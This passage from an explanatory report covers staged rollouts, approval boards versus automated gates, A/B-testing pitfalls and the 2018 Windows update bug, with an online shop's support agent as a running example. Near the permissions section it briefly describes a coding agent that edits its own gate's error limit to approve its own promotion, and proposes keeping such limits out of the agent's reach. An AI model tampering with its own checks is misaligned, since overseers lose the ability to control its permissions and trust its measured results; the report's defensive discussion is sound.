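| Tool list | The software loads it at the start of a run, sometimes from another company's server | A tool starts to require a field that the agent doesn't send |
| Memory | The agent adds notes as it works | The notes contain a false rule, or grow too long for the model to read |
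| Model settings | An employee changes a value, such as how much the model reasons before it answers | The agent makes more mistakes without any error message |
| Policy data | Staff update a table | Somebody leaves the refund limit blank |

Anthropic, for example, traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent partly to a reasoning setting and a line in the prompt.

Changes to safety controls can also cause outages. On 27 February 2026, Google changed a setting in the safety filter that all its Gemini models share. Google Cloud (2026) reports that some requests then overloaded the filter, and customers who used Gemini through Google's cloud platform got more errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, mainly in the US and on the global service. Monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they rolled the change back and added capacity. The outage affected every Gemini model on the platform,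 from version 2.0 to previews of 3.0, so staying on an older model did not protect customers.

The Google, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare faults caused crashes, which monitoring can detect. A language model will accept almost any text as a prompt, so if the shop's prompt loses its paragraph on refund approvals, the agent will probably keep answering politely and start approving refunds that it should have passed to staff. As with Grok, a canary that counts failed requests would not detect the problem.

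The shop can catch some of these faults before the agent reads the text. Ordinary code can check that the prompt contains every required section, that the refund limit is a number and that the notes are below a maximum length. If a check fails, the software keeps the last version that passed. The shop can also combine the prompt, tool list, settings and model version into one numbered release and send that through the canary, so that the canary tests the combination customers will get. The canary would need to compare what the agent does between the old and new releases, such as how much money it refunds per conversation.

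Memory can't go into the numbered release because it changes all the time, and it can outlast a rollback. Suppose a faulty prompt leads the agent to write in its notes that customers don't need to send photos of damaged goods. The shop finds the mistake and restores the old prompt, but the old version reads the same notes and keeps paying out without photos. The shop could label each note with the release that wrote it, and remove a release's notes when it withdraws the release. This would remove some useful notes too, but staff could review them and restore the good ones.

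## Approval boards and automated gates: the evidence

After an outage, a company often starts requiring someone to approve changes before they reach production. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* notes that some firms set up approval boards after a series of failed deployments, and others to comply with laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which governs the accounts of US companies. Other firms leave the decision to an automated gate. The operator of an AI agent must also choose whether a person or a program decides when the agent may do more.

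### How a board and a gate decide

A change advisory board is a group of people who assess, approve and schedule changes. At the online shop, it might include managers from engineering, security, finance and customer support. An engineer files a ticket that describes the change, its risks and how to undo it. The board reads the ticket, questions the engineer, and then approves, postpones or rejects the change. In the classic arrangement, the board meets every two weeks, according to Forrester's *The New Change Management*.

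An automated gate is a program that lets a change advance only while its tests and live measurements stay within set limits. Canary verdicts like Google's and Netflix's can serve as gates. The payments company Stripe (2024) describes its gate in an annual letter to customers. Each change first goes through about 1.4 million automated tests, then enters a mock production environment, where Stripe checks that engineers can both install and undo it. The change then goes to one production machine, then to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic, and so on, with pauses in between. Software checks each rollout against 55,000 metrics. If any looks abnormal, the machines with the new code stop receiving traffic, and machines with an older version take over.

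Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, reports that every change to Stripe's API goes through a strict review as well as the automated gate. A badly designed API can work perfectly and still be a nuisance to customers for years.

### The best case for each

Forrester argues that change management has legitimate goals however a company builds its software, including coordination and a record for auditors. Coordination is probably the hardest of these for an automated gate. Suppose the shop's payments and warehouse teams both plan to change the order database on the same Saturday. Each change could pass its own tests and still break the other. A board that has both tickets can move one to Monday, while a gate would detect the conflict only after customers' orders started to fail.

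A board also separates duties, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change. Without this rule, one dishonest or careless engineer could release a change to customers without anyone else's approval. The board's record shows who accepted the risk, which regulators and courts may want to know. But a board approves a plan, which can still go wrong when someone carries it out. Knight Capital's 2012 release would have failed even with a board's approval, because a technician missed one of the eight servers.

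The first argument for an automated gate over an approval board is speed. If changes finish at random times and the board meets every two weeks, a change waits a week on average, so engineers tend to release many changes together. Suppose each change has a 1.6% chance of causing an incident and the team completes 20 in two weeks. A release that contains all 20 has a 28% chance of including at least one bad change. Releasing them separately would produce just as many bad changes on average, but after each incident the engineers would have one change to investigate instead of 20.

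A gate also tests the change on real traffic, while a board has to predict the effects from a description. And a gate can handle more changes than any committee. Stripe (2023) reported 5,978 deployments for 2022, or 16.4 a day. A board that met for four hours every two weeks would have about 230 deployments to review at each meeting, with about a minute for each.

### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence against boards comes from *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. They analysed the State of DevOps surveys from 2014 to 2017, which asked people in the software industry how their organisations worked. The book measures software delivery in four ways:

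- lead time, from an engineer's finished code to that code running in production
- deployment frequency
- the time it takes to restore service after a failure
- change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure

Forsgren and colleagues, as quoted by Octopus Deploy, found that approval by someone outside the team was associated with worse lead time, deployment frequency and restore time, and had no correlation with change failure rate. They concluded that external approval doesn't make production more stable.

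The surveys continued under the name DORA, a research programme now part of Google. DORA (2019) advised organisations to replace heavyweight external approval with review by colleagues. Such review can still separate duties, because the reviewer is not the author. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* repeats that approval by a board or a senior manager harms delivery, and adds that performance is higher where team members clearly understand the approval process. A confusing process may therefore cause some of the harm that the surveys associate with boards.

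Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* had similar findings. Firms that had gone furthest in combining development and operations were nearly three times as likely to have highly effective change management, and the most effective firms relied much less on manual approval. Puppet, CircleCI and Octopus Deploy all sell automation software, so they gain if firms automate approvals.

A survey like this can show that slow delivery and external approval occur together. The link with lead time is plausible because waiting for a meeting takes time. The lack of a correlation with failures is harder to interpret, because firms don't adopt boards at random. Suppose 20% of changes at risky firms would fail without a board, and boards cut that to 15%. If safer firms have no boards and also see 15% fail, a survey would find no correlation, even though boards prevented a quarter of the failures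 at the risky firms. Surveys could also make boards look more effective than they are if well-funded firms are more likely to have both boards and good engineers.

The respondents also reported their own organisations' performance. An engineer frustrated with an approval board may answer more negatively about everything else, which would create part of the correlation.

### What 23 financial firms' records show

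The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, avoided part of this problem by asking for records of what firms had changed and what had broken. In 2021, FCA's *Implementing technology change* analysed more than a million changes that firms had made in 2019. The main sample was 23 firms: eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers. Four more supplied their complete logs. The incident rates differed by type of change:

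| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | More than 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | More than 33,000 | 1.5% |

Approval boards were one of the main controls on major changes, yet they approved more than 90% of those they reviewed. At some firms, the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA suggested that many boards do more to schedule changes than to check their quality.

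These figures don't show that boards are useless, although they look unfavorable. Firms send major changes to a board because they expect more trouble from those changes, and nobody knows how many would have failed without the board. A board can also prevent failures without rejecting anything, if engineers prepare more carefully because they expect difficult questions.

The approval rate says little about a board's judgement either. Imagine two boards that each review 1,000 changes, 50 of which would cause an incident, and that each reject 50. One board has good judgement and the other picks at random:

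| | Good judgement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected changes that were bad | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| Bad changes that reach production | 25 | 47 or 48 |
| Incident rate among approved changes | 2.6% | 5% |

Both boards approve 95% of changes, so their approval rates don't distinguish them. The board that rejected nothing in 2019 is easier to assess, because any benefit it had must have come from better preparation, changed plans or better timing.

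The review's other findings support both sides. Firms that made small, frequent releases had fewer and milder incidents, which favours gates. So did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, which suggests that settled procedures help. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, the approach that the State of DevOps surveys recommend, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA said the sample was too small to draw a conclusion from that. The same caution applies to its other comparisons, because with 23 firms and dozens of characteristics, some patterns will appear by chance.

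The records are also flawed. The review's main text lists 13,767 incidents from changes, but an annex lists nearly 20,000, perhaps because it includes the four extra firms. Each firm also decided which changes were "major" or "emergency", and the emergency share varied so much that some firms may have classed changes as emergencies that others treated as routine.

Firms told the FCA that some changes are hard to split up, particularly those a new regulation requires by a fixed date. If the law changes at midnight on 1 January, a bank can install the code early but may have to turn it on for all customers at once. A gate then gives less protection, and people have to judge the plan in advance.

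### Stripe's rejections and Slack's rollbacks

Stripe's gate rejected far more than the banks' boards did. The 1,100 automatic rollbacks in 2022 were about 18% of its deployments. The gate may have prevented hundreds of outages, but engineers may also have come to use it as another round of testing, or it may have rejected many good releases. If engineers retried failed deployments, the count may also include the same fault several times. Stripe doesn't say which of these happened.

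Many of the 1,100 rollbacks could be false alarms. If a gate checks 55,000 independent metrics and each has a one in a million chance of looking abnormal by accident, it will reject about 5% of good releases. The true figure would differ because real metrics overlap. Stripe also reported the number of metrics a year after the number of rollbacks.

A high rejection rate at a gate is as hard to interpret as a low one at a board, because in both cases the company needs to know what the rejected changes would have done. It can learn more from a gate, because the rejected release ran for a while and left measurements, while a change that a board rejects on paper leaves none. Engineers can check a sample of the 1,100 rejected releases for real faults, or run some of them again against the old version.

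Stripe also described an incident on 8 February 2024 in which a faulty change got past the earlier steps and reached 1% of the company's most critical traffic. The incident lasted six minutes, and the three customers it affected most had 39, 15 and 12 payments fail. Stripe called it the biggest incident of the year up to mid-March. No board could have reacted in six minutes, but a reviewer might have spotted the mistake beforehand. Stripe says that several problems had to coincide for the change to harm customers, and that it fixed all of them.

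The messaging company Slack built its gate in stages. Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that changes to its main web servers' code caused more incidents than changes to anything else. Engineers spent about three months building automatic monitoring, then another three confirming that its alarms matched real harm to customers, while people still did the rollbacks by hand. Slack then automated the rollbacks, many of which kept the harm to customers under ten minutes.

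Slack's account compares one company before and after a change, without a control group. Other improvements over the same period may have helped, and companies are more likely to publish projects that worked. Still, Slack sensibly let the program act alone only after people had checked its decisions, and a cautious operator would do the same with an agent.

### When AI writes the changes

AI tools increase the number of changes that a board or reviewer has to read. According to paddo, the head of the hosting company Vercel claims that coding agents now start more than half of its six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of those are previews that customers never see, so the figure is better evidence of who starts deployments than of what reaches production.

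Reviewers may also be less able to spot faults in AI-written code. In a June 2026 survey of 200 engineering leaders by the monitoring company New Relic, 94% rated AI-written code as better than human-written code at the time of review, yet 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. However, firms now have much more AI-written code, so it could cause more incidents even if each change were safer. Faros AI, which analyses data from software teams, found that changes merged with no review rose by 31.3% across 22,000 developers. paddo doesn't give the starting level, so the unreviewed share could have risen from 2% to under 3% or from 40% to over 50%. As paddo points out, neither company matched individual reviews to later failures, so the data can't show that skipping a review caused an outage.

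In DORA's 2025 survey, greater use of AI was similarly associated with faster but less stable delivery. As in the earlier surveys, this is a correlation in self-reported data.

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after several outages, Amazon would require senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed that AI-written code had caused the outages. Such a rule is closer to peer review than to an approval board, because a senior engineer can read the code and may know the system well. It would add a second human check to the pipeline Clare Liguori described in 2020, where nobody had to look at a change again after a colleague reviewed it.

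Finding time for these reviews is difficult. Suppose the shop's engineers make 20 changes a day without AI and 60 with it, and a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing all 60 would take 30 hours a day, almost the full working time of four senior engineers. If only one were available, they would have eight minutes for each review. The shop could require senior approval only where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as in changes to payments, and rely on the automated gate for the rest. That would target the risk better than a rule based on who or what wrote the code, especially once nearly every engineer uses AI.

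### Deciding when an agent may do more

For an AI agent, the decision is whether to add a permission such as issuing refunds. A gate can make this decision only if something measurable gets worse when the agent misuses the permission, and gets worse soon enough. The shop might sort its proposals like this:

| Proposed permission | Sign of a mistake | Time until it appears | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
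| Answer order questions without review | The customer asks again | Days | Gate |
| Refund up to $50 without approval | Staff find errors in a daily sample | A day | Gate, under a limit set by a board |
| Close accounts that it suspects of fraud | Honest customers complain, or just leave | Months, or never | Board |
| Edit the price list | Wrong prices for every customer | Minutes, but everyone is affected | Board |

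A gate is also poor at catching rare mistakes, because they take a long time to show up in a small canary. Suppose a mistake is so serious that the shop wants it to occur in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. To be about 95% confident of that, the shop would need 300,000 conversations without the mistake, which would take more than four years if the canary reached 1% of customers. Giving the permission to all customers would cut that to 15 days, but it would expose everyone to the risk the shop wants to measure.

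For such a permission, somebody has to judge from other evidence, such as tests with simulated customers, the agent's record on similar tasks and the worst loss the payment system would allow. A board can also consider whether the shop needs the permission at all. The evidence from banks gives little reason to assume its members will judge these risks well. To check, the shop can have each member write down, before each decision, how likely they think a serious mistake is. After a year, it can see whether the permissions that worried the board went wrong more often than the rest.

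Measurements can also look good while people using the system notice a problem, as when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite its expert testers' doubts. A board that can stop a release can weigh such doubts, whereas an automated gate checks only the signals that engineers thought to include.

The shop can use a simpler procedure to withdraw a permission than to grant one. A gate should be able to withdraw it immediately, without a meeting, because wrongly withdrawing a permission usually wastes some staff time, while wrongly keeping one can do much more harm. Restoring the permission can wait until somebody has looked at what happened.

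The shop could also introduce the gate the way Slack did. For the first few months, the gate would only recommend when to add a permission, and the board would decide. If the recommendation differed from the board's decision, staff would read the conversations to see which was right. Once the gate had proved reliable for one kind of permission, such as small refunds, the board could let it decide those cases alone.

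The agent must have no access to the gate's settings, because an agent that could edit its own error limit would in effect be approving its own promotion. This matters most for a coding agent, since the gate's limits are often stored in the repository the agent edits. A team can store the limits where the agent can't write and require a person to approve any change to them.

A gate also helps with changes that nobody submits for approval. In the FCA's review, most firms did not track their suppliers' changes, although change caused 22% of incidents at third parties. If the shop rents its language model and the supplier updates it without notice, the board has nothing to review. A gate that keeps comparing the agent's refunds and complaints with last month's would probably detect a large shift and reduce the agent's permissions until somebody investigated.

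## When the comparison misleads: sample ratio mismatch, novelty effects and interference

A gate widens an agent's reach or permissions when the new version compares well with the old one. That comparison can be wrong even when the statistics are correct, because some users may be missing from one group, users may behave differently in the first week than later, or the new version may affect the control group.

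### When users go missing

Suppose a service splits 100,000 users evenly between an old and a new version, but its records show 50,600 with the old version and 49,400 with the new. The gap looks harmless. To find out whether chance could explain it, engineers use a chi-squared test. For each group, they take the difference between the actual and expected numbers, square it, and divide by the expected number. Then they add the results:

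χ² = (50,600 − 50,000)² / 50,000 + (49,400 − 50,000)² / 50,000 = 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4

A random even split would give a value this large only about 15 times in 100,000 (p ≈ 0.00015). Something other than chance has almost certainly removed users from one group or added them to the other. Engineers call this imbalance a sample ratio mismatch and should treat the experiment's result as void until they find the cause.

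The missing users are often the ones the change affected most. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the news site MSN of a picture carousel with 16 cards instead of 12. The team expected engagement to rise, but the results showed a drop and a mismatch warning. Some users had engaged so much with the longer carousel that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them. After engineers fixed this, the results showed higher engagement with the longer carousel.

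The error can also hide harm. Vermeer, in *Frequently Asked Questions*, gives figures from a real test of a web page that took about five seconds longer to load than the old one. Some visitors probably left before the page could record them:

| Group | Visitors | Conversions | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old page | 9,463 | 235 | 2.48% |
| New page, as recorded | 7,681 | 193 | 2.51% |
| New page, if the missing visitors left | 9,463 | 193 | 2.04% |

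The new page seemed slightly better, but it may have cut conversions by 18%.

*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019) reports a mismatch in about 6% of the experiments Microsoft ran in a year. At that rate, a product with 10,000 experiments a year would have more than one mismatch a day. LinkedIn once had mismatches in about 10% of the experiments in which it analysed only users who met some condition. Both companies had spent years fixing the causes, so the problem may be more common elsewhere.

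A sample ratio mismatch can arise at any stage of an experiment. A faulty user ID can put people in the wrong group, a redirect can lose some of them, and a program that combines logs can drop records. An analyst can also cause a mismatch by selecting users on a condition that only one group can meet. If the online shop adds a coupon box for the treatment group and analyses only customers who saw it, the analysis excludes the whole control group.

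Microsoft voids a test only if the p-value from the sample ratio check is below 0.0005. In 10,000 sound experiments, that threshold gives about 5 false alarms, while the 0.01 threshold in Vermeer's now-retired checking tool would give about 100. Repeated checking raises both numbers. LaunchDarkly applies the check to its monitored rollouts as well as to experiments (*Sample ratio mismatch*).

Staged rollouts can create a mismatch of their own if engineers combine data from different steps. Suppose the shop's new support agent is exactly as good as the old one, but both make more mistakes on Saturdays, when customers ask harder questions:

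| Day | Old agent's conversations | New agent's conversations | Error rate of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, at 1% reach | 19,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Saturday, at 50% reach | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4% |

Over both days, the old agent got 2.7% of its conversations wrong and the new one 4.0%, because nearly all the new agent's conversations took place on Saturday. Comparing the agents within each day removes this false difference.

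### An agent that loses its own failures

Suppose the shop's software saves a record of each conversation when it ends. The old agent handles 10,000 conversations and gets 200 wrong, or 2%. The new agent also receives 10,000, but crashes or times out in 300 of them and leaves no record of those. It gets 150 of the remaining 9,700 wrong, or 1.5%. The new agent appears to have cut mistakes by almost a quarter, but if the lost conversations count as failures, its failure rate is 4.5%.

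The chi-squared test won't reliably catch this. With 10,000 and 9,700 records, χ² is 4.6 and p is about 0.03, which is well above Microsoft's threshold. At this group size, the agent would have to lose about 5% of its conversations before the test flagged a mismatch.

The shop can solve this by saving a record when it assigns a conversation to a version, before the agent starts work. Any conversation that has a start but no end then counts as a failure. If the shop has already lost the records, it can calculate the best and worst cases, using a method Vermeer describes. Here, the new agent's error rate is between 1.5% and 4.5%. The old agent's 2% falls inside that range, so the shop can't tell which agent is better.

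Some runs go unfinished because of the computing environment rather than the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that computing resources alone can change an agent's score by several percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the gap between the set-ups with the most and least resources reached 6 points. According to a summary of the post by ZenML, a software company, the system shut down an agent's environment as soon as it exceeded its memory limit, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run.

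Terminal-Bench changed its limits on time, memory and processing power in version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with generous limits, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the maximum length. An operator can do the same before a rollout, give both versions the same limits, and record why each run stopped. If the new version needs more memory than it will have in production, the resulting failures should still count against the release.

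### How Google measured what users learn

Users may click on a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, which is called a novelty effect. They may also learn slowly, so a change that looks harmless at first does damage later. Google studied this slower learning in its search advertising, where users who often see poor ads become less willing to click on any ad, a habit known as ads blindness.

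A long test alone doesn't measure the learning effect well. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that the immediate effect of a change also drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and that this drift can be larger than the learning effect. They tried to correct for the drift with statistical models and found this practically impossible.

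Their solution was to change what they compared. After several months of showing different ads to two groups, Google showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what users had experienced earlier. But engineers had to wait until the end of the test for an answer, so Google added a group that saw the new ads for only one day:

| Group | Ads before today | Ads today |
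|---|---|---|
| Long exposure | New | New |
| One-day exposure | Old | New |
| Control | Old | Old |

On any given day, the long-exposure and one-day groups see the same ads, so the difference between them measures learning. The difference between the one-day group and the control measures the immediate effect. Google picks a new one-day group each day from a large pool of users who normally see the old ads, so engineers can follow the learning as it happens. In practice, Google tracks browser cookies (small identifying files) rather than people.

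After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, with the same learning rate in every case. For example, if half of such a shift happened in 30 days, a one-week test would capture only 15% of it, and a 90-day test 88%.

Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years because of these findings. Hohnhold and colleagues say this benefited both users and the business, although their post gives no revenue figures. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind the post, found that the quality of the ads users had seen or clicked on drove the change in their behaviour. A model based on ad quality could predict the long-term effect of many changes, but it relied on few data points because each study took about three months. Changes to the page's appearance were much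 harder to model.

### How people change around an agent

People who use an agent learn how to phrase requests, what to check and what to delegate. Most of Zup's developers, for example, eventually stopped approving each edit, so a one-week canary would have tested the agent mostly with users who were still checking its work.

The same could happen to the shop's staff. Suppose the agent drafts replies to 20,000 customers a day and gets 400 wrong. Staff who are new to checking drafts might catch 90% of the mistakes, so 40 would reach customers. After three months of mostly good drafts, they might catch only 70%, so 120 would reach customers even though the agent hasn't changed.

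The shop could measure this with Google's method. It would give some staff the agent's drafts for three months, and on a given day give the same drafts to colleagues who normally write replies themselves. If it plants known mistakes in those drafts, the difference in how many each group catches shows how much attention has slipped.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran into a different problem when it tried to measure people's work with AI over time. Experienced open-source developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that tasks took about 20% longer with AI between February and June 2025. The developers believed that AI had sped them up (Bowley, *METR’s developer productivity research*, 2026).

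METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Bowley writes that by then developers relied on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it. According to the blogger Moon (2026), 30% to 50% of them held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first experiment writes that he had also held back important or daunting tasks.

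METR estimated that developers who returned for the second experiment took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. METR believes that AI probably sped up developers by late 2025, but that the missing tasks make the size of the gain unclear. Bowley objects to posts that present the result as an 18% boost.

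Suppose AI saves half the time on 40 of 100 equally long tasks, and 5% on the other 60. The average saving is 23%, but if developers hold back the 40 tasks with the larger saving, the experiment measures only 5%. A chi-squared test can't detect the missing tasks because developers hold them back before METR assigns tasks to groups, so both groups shrink together.

The two experiments can't separate learning from progress in AI, since the models improved as the developers gained experience. But they suggest that a long-term control group will be hard to keep. If a company withholds its new agent from half its staff for three months, some may refuse or quietly use another AI tool, and the company would be comparing two groups that both use AI.

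### Interference in a marketplace

A standard comparison assumes that the version one user gets doesn't affect anyone else's result. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. It fails in a marketplace, where sellers compete for the same buyers.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting error on Airbnb, where people rent out homes. For six days in March 2019, Airbnb raised guest fees on some of 2.6 million homes and lowered them on the rest. A guest who sees both kinds may choose the cheaper home. Some bookings then move from the higher-fee homes to the lower-fee ones, which wouldn't happen if every fee rose, so the comparison exaggerates the bookings lost to higher fees.

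Holtz and colleagues use a simple model, in which T is 1 if a home has the higher fee and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the share of its competitors with the higher fee:

bookings = a + b × T + g × S + random variation

If Airbnb raises every fee, T (whether a home has the higher fee) and S (the share of its competitors that do) both go from 0 to 1, so the full effect is b + g. If it assigns fees to homes individually, S is about the same in both groups, so comparing them gives only b. On Airbnb, b was negative and g was positive.

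To reduce the error, the researchers grouped homes that people tended to view in the same search session into clusters of up to 1,000. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned fees home by home. In the rest, every home in a cluster got the same treatment. The home-by-home comparison showed a loss of 0.345 bookings per home, and the cluster comparison showed a loss of 0.277, so about 20% of the first figure was error, give or take 9 points. The true error is probably larger, because guests also compare homes from different clusters.

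This was one price change on one site, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to other services. Interference can also make a comparison understate a feature's effect. If a new feature makes people post more on a social network, for example, their friends in the control group may post more too, which narrows the difference between the groups.

### What agents share

Two versions of an agent can affect each other through anything they both use:

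| Shared thing | What the new version might do | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Break code that the old version then has to work with | Hides the fault |
| Job queue | Take longer over each job, so every job waits | Hides the delay |
| Rate limit (the number of model calls a supplier allows per minute) | Make more calls, so the supplier refuses some from both versions | Hides the extra load |
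| Cache | Reuse answers that the old version stored | Flatters the new version |
| Human reviewers | Produce drafts that take longer to check, so staff rush the others | Hides the extra work |

Suppose the shop can make 1,000 model calls a minute. It starts 80 agent runs a minute, and each takes 10 calls, for a total of 800. A new version needs 20 calls per run. At 10% reach, the total is 880, which is still under the limit. At 50%, it is 1,200, and the supplier refuses one call in six. It refuses calls from both versions at the same rate, so their error rates per call look identical. At full reach, the total is 1,600, and more than a third of the calls fail. Fixed targets would catch the problem at 50%, since both versions would miss them. The shop could catch it at 10% by measuring the new version's calls per run and multiplying by the number of runs it expects at full reach.

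Separate experiments can also interfere with each other, as two did at Anthropic when they hid a bug in Claude Code, its coding agent.

### Cluster and switchback designs

To limit interference, an operator can assign versions to whole groups that share resources. For a coding agent, a natural group is the repository, so that all runs in one repository use the same version. The cost is precision, because runs in the same repository tend to succeed or fail together and each one adds less information. Statisticians estimate the cost with this factor, where m is the number of runs per group and r is how strongly their results are correlated:

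extra data needed = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With 50 runs per repository and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. A test that needs 1,140 independent runs per version, like the shop's test for a rise in errors from 2% to 4%, would then need about 3,900 runs from 79 repositories per version.

Airbnb also lost precision. Its cluster comparison covered three times as many homes as its home-by-home comparison, but the margin of error was almost the same. The loss can be far greater when clusters differ greatly in size. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025), on experiments at LinkedIn, reports that the variance is at least 100 times larger when the company assigns whole customer accounts instead of individual members, so the smallest difference the test can detect is about ten times as large. One account may have more than 10,000 members and another only two. A single large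 account can also make the number of members in each test group very uneven, even when nothing is wrong, so engineers need to count accounts when they check for a sample ratio mismatch.

The shop's 20 cells could serve as clusters if each had its own reviewers and its own share of the rate limit. If the cells' normal error rates differ by about half a percentage point around 2%, a test with ten cells on each version could detect a difference of about 0.7 points between versions, but it could miss a smaller one however long it ran. Adjusting for each cell's pre-test error rate would help, much as Holtz and colleagues adjusted for each home's past bookings.

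Another option is two-sided randomisation, which Columbia Business School describes for marketplaces. The shop would randomly choose half of its conversations and half of its reviewers. The new agent would handle only the chosen conversations that go to chosen reviewers, and the old agent would handle the rest. If the chosen reviewers do worse on the old agent's drafts than their colleagues do, the new agent's drafts are probably taking up their time. This works for reviewers, but it can't separate two versions that share a rate limit.

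In a switchback design, the operator moves everyone between versions at random times. The shop might choose a version for each four-hour block, so that the two never compete for the queue at the same time. Over two weeks, the agents would handle 280,000 conversations, but the shop would have only 84 blocks to compare. The website owner Gwern used two-day blocks in 2017 to test whether advertising reduced his site's total traffic. He couldn't assign ads visit by visit, because a reader put off by ads might also stop sharing the site with others. Traffic on one day closely resembled traffic on the next, so standard tests had little power to detect a loss, and he needed a model that accounted for that correlation.

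Switchbacks are also prone to carryover, where one block affects the next. Holtz and colleagues consider them a poor fit for Airbnb because guests may visit the site for days or weeks before booking. If the new agent leaves a backlog, the old one inherits it. The shop could discard the first hour of each four-hour block, but it would lose a quarter of its data. That wouldn't help with lasting changes, such as code the agent has merged or notes it has saved.

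A switchback also exposes every customer to the new version while that version is running, so it doesn't limit how many customers a fault can reach, as a small canary does. The shop could run the switchback inside a single cell, or wait until an ordinary canary has ruled out serious faults.

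## Unrepresentative first users: Windows 10 in 2018 and two Claude products

Even if a canary and its control are equal in size and don't affect each other, comparing them can mislead the operator if both groups use the product differently from everyone else. This problem is called cohort bias, where a cohort is any group of users that engineers study together.

The failure rate that a group sees is a sum over the situations in which its members use the product:

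failure rate = share₁ × fail₁ + share₂ × fail₂ + …

Here shareᵢ is how often situation i occurs in that group's use, and failᵢ is how often the product fails in that situation.

Suppose a new version of a coding agent breaks half of the sessions that a user leaves and later resumes. The company's staff rarely resume a session, but its customers often do:

| Situation | How often the bug breaks it | Share of staff use | Share of customers' use |
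|---|---|---|---|
| New session | 0% | 98% | 70% |
| Resumed session | 50% | 2% | 30% |
| Sessions that the bug breaks | | 1% | 15% |

If 4% of sessions fail for other reasons, the bug raises the failure rate to about 5% for staff and about 18% for customers. A conventional test with the same settings as the shop's earlier one needs about 7,300 sessions per group to detect the increase among staff, but only about 70 to detect the increase among customers. Staff could therefore use the new version for weeks without noticing the bug.

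### The Windows update that deleted files

Microsoft began releasing the October 2018 Update for Windows 10 on 2 October. It paused the release within days because the update had deleted some users' files (Fortune, 2018). Windows Insiders, volunteers who install early versions and report problems, had described the same fault up to three months earlier.

The fault came from a fix for an earlier complaint. Windows users can redirect a standard folder such as Documents, for example to a second drive. After the previous update, some users who had done this complained of an extra, empty copy of the folder. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that engineers added code to remove the empty copies. Combined with another change, this code deleted the old folder even if it still held files, so users who had redirected Documents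 without moving their old files lost them. An early version of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, had redirected folders without moving the old files for people who turned on automatic saving.

Microsoft said users had reported lost files on 0.01% of installations, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 30 out of 300,000 testers would have lost files. If the update had reached all of the more than 700 million devices then running Windows 10, about 70,000 of them would have lost files.

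Journalists gave two explanations of why Microsoft missed the early reports. Thurrott's *Microsoft Has A Software Quality Problem* found that the reports had only 3 to 10 upvotes each in Feedback Hub, the app that Insiders use, and sat beneath thousands of others, including requests for a more modern design. The app was supposed to group similar reports and add up their votes, but MacSurfer's *Windows 10 1809 bungle* quotes Rafael Rivera, who follows Microsoft closely, as saying that the grouping had failed.

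Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* says, citing unnamed sources, that engineers did read the reports but mistook the problem for an older, harmless one. Windows sometimes logged people into a temporary account after an update, so their folders looked empty although the files were safe. Microsoft had already added a message to explain this.

Better sorting would have helped if Thurrott is right, but if Windows Central is right, engineers needed to ask the testers whether the files were still on the disk. Thurrott inferred its explanation from the vote counts, so Windows Central's is probably closer to what happened, though anonymous sources inside a company may rather admit to an honest mistake than to neglect.

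In either case, the testers had encountered the fault, so an unrepresentative group was not the main problem. The formula above counts a lost photo album and a slow menu as one failure each, and Microsoft's measurements could do the same. *Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience* (Liles and Mauceri, 2019) describes more than 1,000 measures that Microsoft checked daily, each with its own target. The target for opening a new tab in Microsoft's web browser was a failure rate of 0.15% or less. The October update would easily have met a similar target for lost files.

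### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft first let Insiders rate how serious a problem was. Windows Central reported that the scale ran from one to ten and expected some Insiders to exaggerate. In April 2019, Microsoft's *Improving the Windows 10 update experience with control, quality and transparency* announced software to sort roughly 20,000 pieces of feedback a day and look for rare but serious problems, especially data loss. Microsoft said this cut the time to detect such problems from days to hours, but it didn't report how many the software missed.

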